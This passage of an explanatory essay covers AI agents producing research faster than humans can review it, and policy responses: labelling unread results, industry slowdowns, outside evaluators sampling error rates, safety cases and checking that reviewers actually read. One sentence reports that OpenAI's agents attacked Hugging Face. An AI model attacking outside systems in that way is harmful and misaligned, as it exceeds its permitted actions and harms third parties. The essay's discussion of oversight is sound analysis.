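The cap on hours could still be useful there. Managers who tell reviewers to finish everything by a deadline will get shallower reviews and may not notice. If they set the hours and depth of review instead, they will see the queue grow and have to decide openly what to leave out. The complete design better fits results that companies send to outsiders, such as OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, though mathematicians have no duty to review them and no single office that could set a cap.

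### Releasing results that nobody has read

Gusev and Bernal Neira would rather publish unread results than hold them back. They want each claim labeled with how it has been checked, if at all. They released their own agents' unedited output as it stood on 25 September 2026. They also want other agents to look for errors while results are still coming in, and they want funding for checking to be planned alongside funding for production.

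Publication brings in more readers who can find errors. One reader found the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts within a day. But publication also passes the checking to people who didn't ask for it, and readers may ignore the labels.

This policy suits mathematics better than AI research because a correct theorem rarely hurts anyone. A correct method for speeding up AI development could help every developer go faster, and McCandlish gave this risk as a reason for redacting METR's report. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that dangerous results need safeguards, and they think losing control would be worst in AI development. They recommend controlling how people use such results, since a regulator or an engineer can refuse to rely on something that nobody understands even if others have produced it.

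They also argue that nobody can control how fast agents produce research. This is plausible for the world as a whole, because anyone with access to a current model can start a run, but a single company can control its own pace. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It did this to secure its research environments, but a company can also pause to let reviewers catch up.

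### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for regulation and a broader industry slowdown, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. ETV Bharat reports that the aim is to let safety measures catch up. Slowing down is a different policy from waiting for human review, because a company could develop models more slowly and still leave most of its results unread, or review everything that matters and still move quickly.

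OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that the company ignored its chief executive.

Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. A few evaluators couldn't read the output of 30,000 agents, but they could check a random sample of the results the company had accepted and publish the error rate. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's report includes such a rate.

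Human review could also concentrate on a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A company could require a similar argument before a large training run, when stopping is still easy. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case would give reviewers one argument to examine instead of thousands of separate results, though they would still have to check the results it relied on. If agents drafted the argument, reviewers would also have to look for unfavourable results it left out.

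Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that institutions decide in advance, rather than under pressure, how to respond when agents reach a given level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains one such level, called "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and the November report. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. Outsiders will find it hard to check the report's conclusion if its evidence remains secret.

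Anthropic has also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A rule requiring human review would probably be harder to enforce among rivals than a limit on computing power. Inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that large computations need, but an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the work. To check that reviewers were reading it, inspectors would have to re-examine a sample of approved results, or plant errors and see how many the company's reviewers caught.
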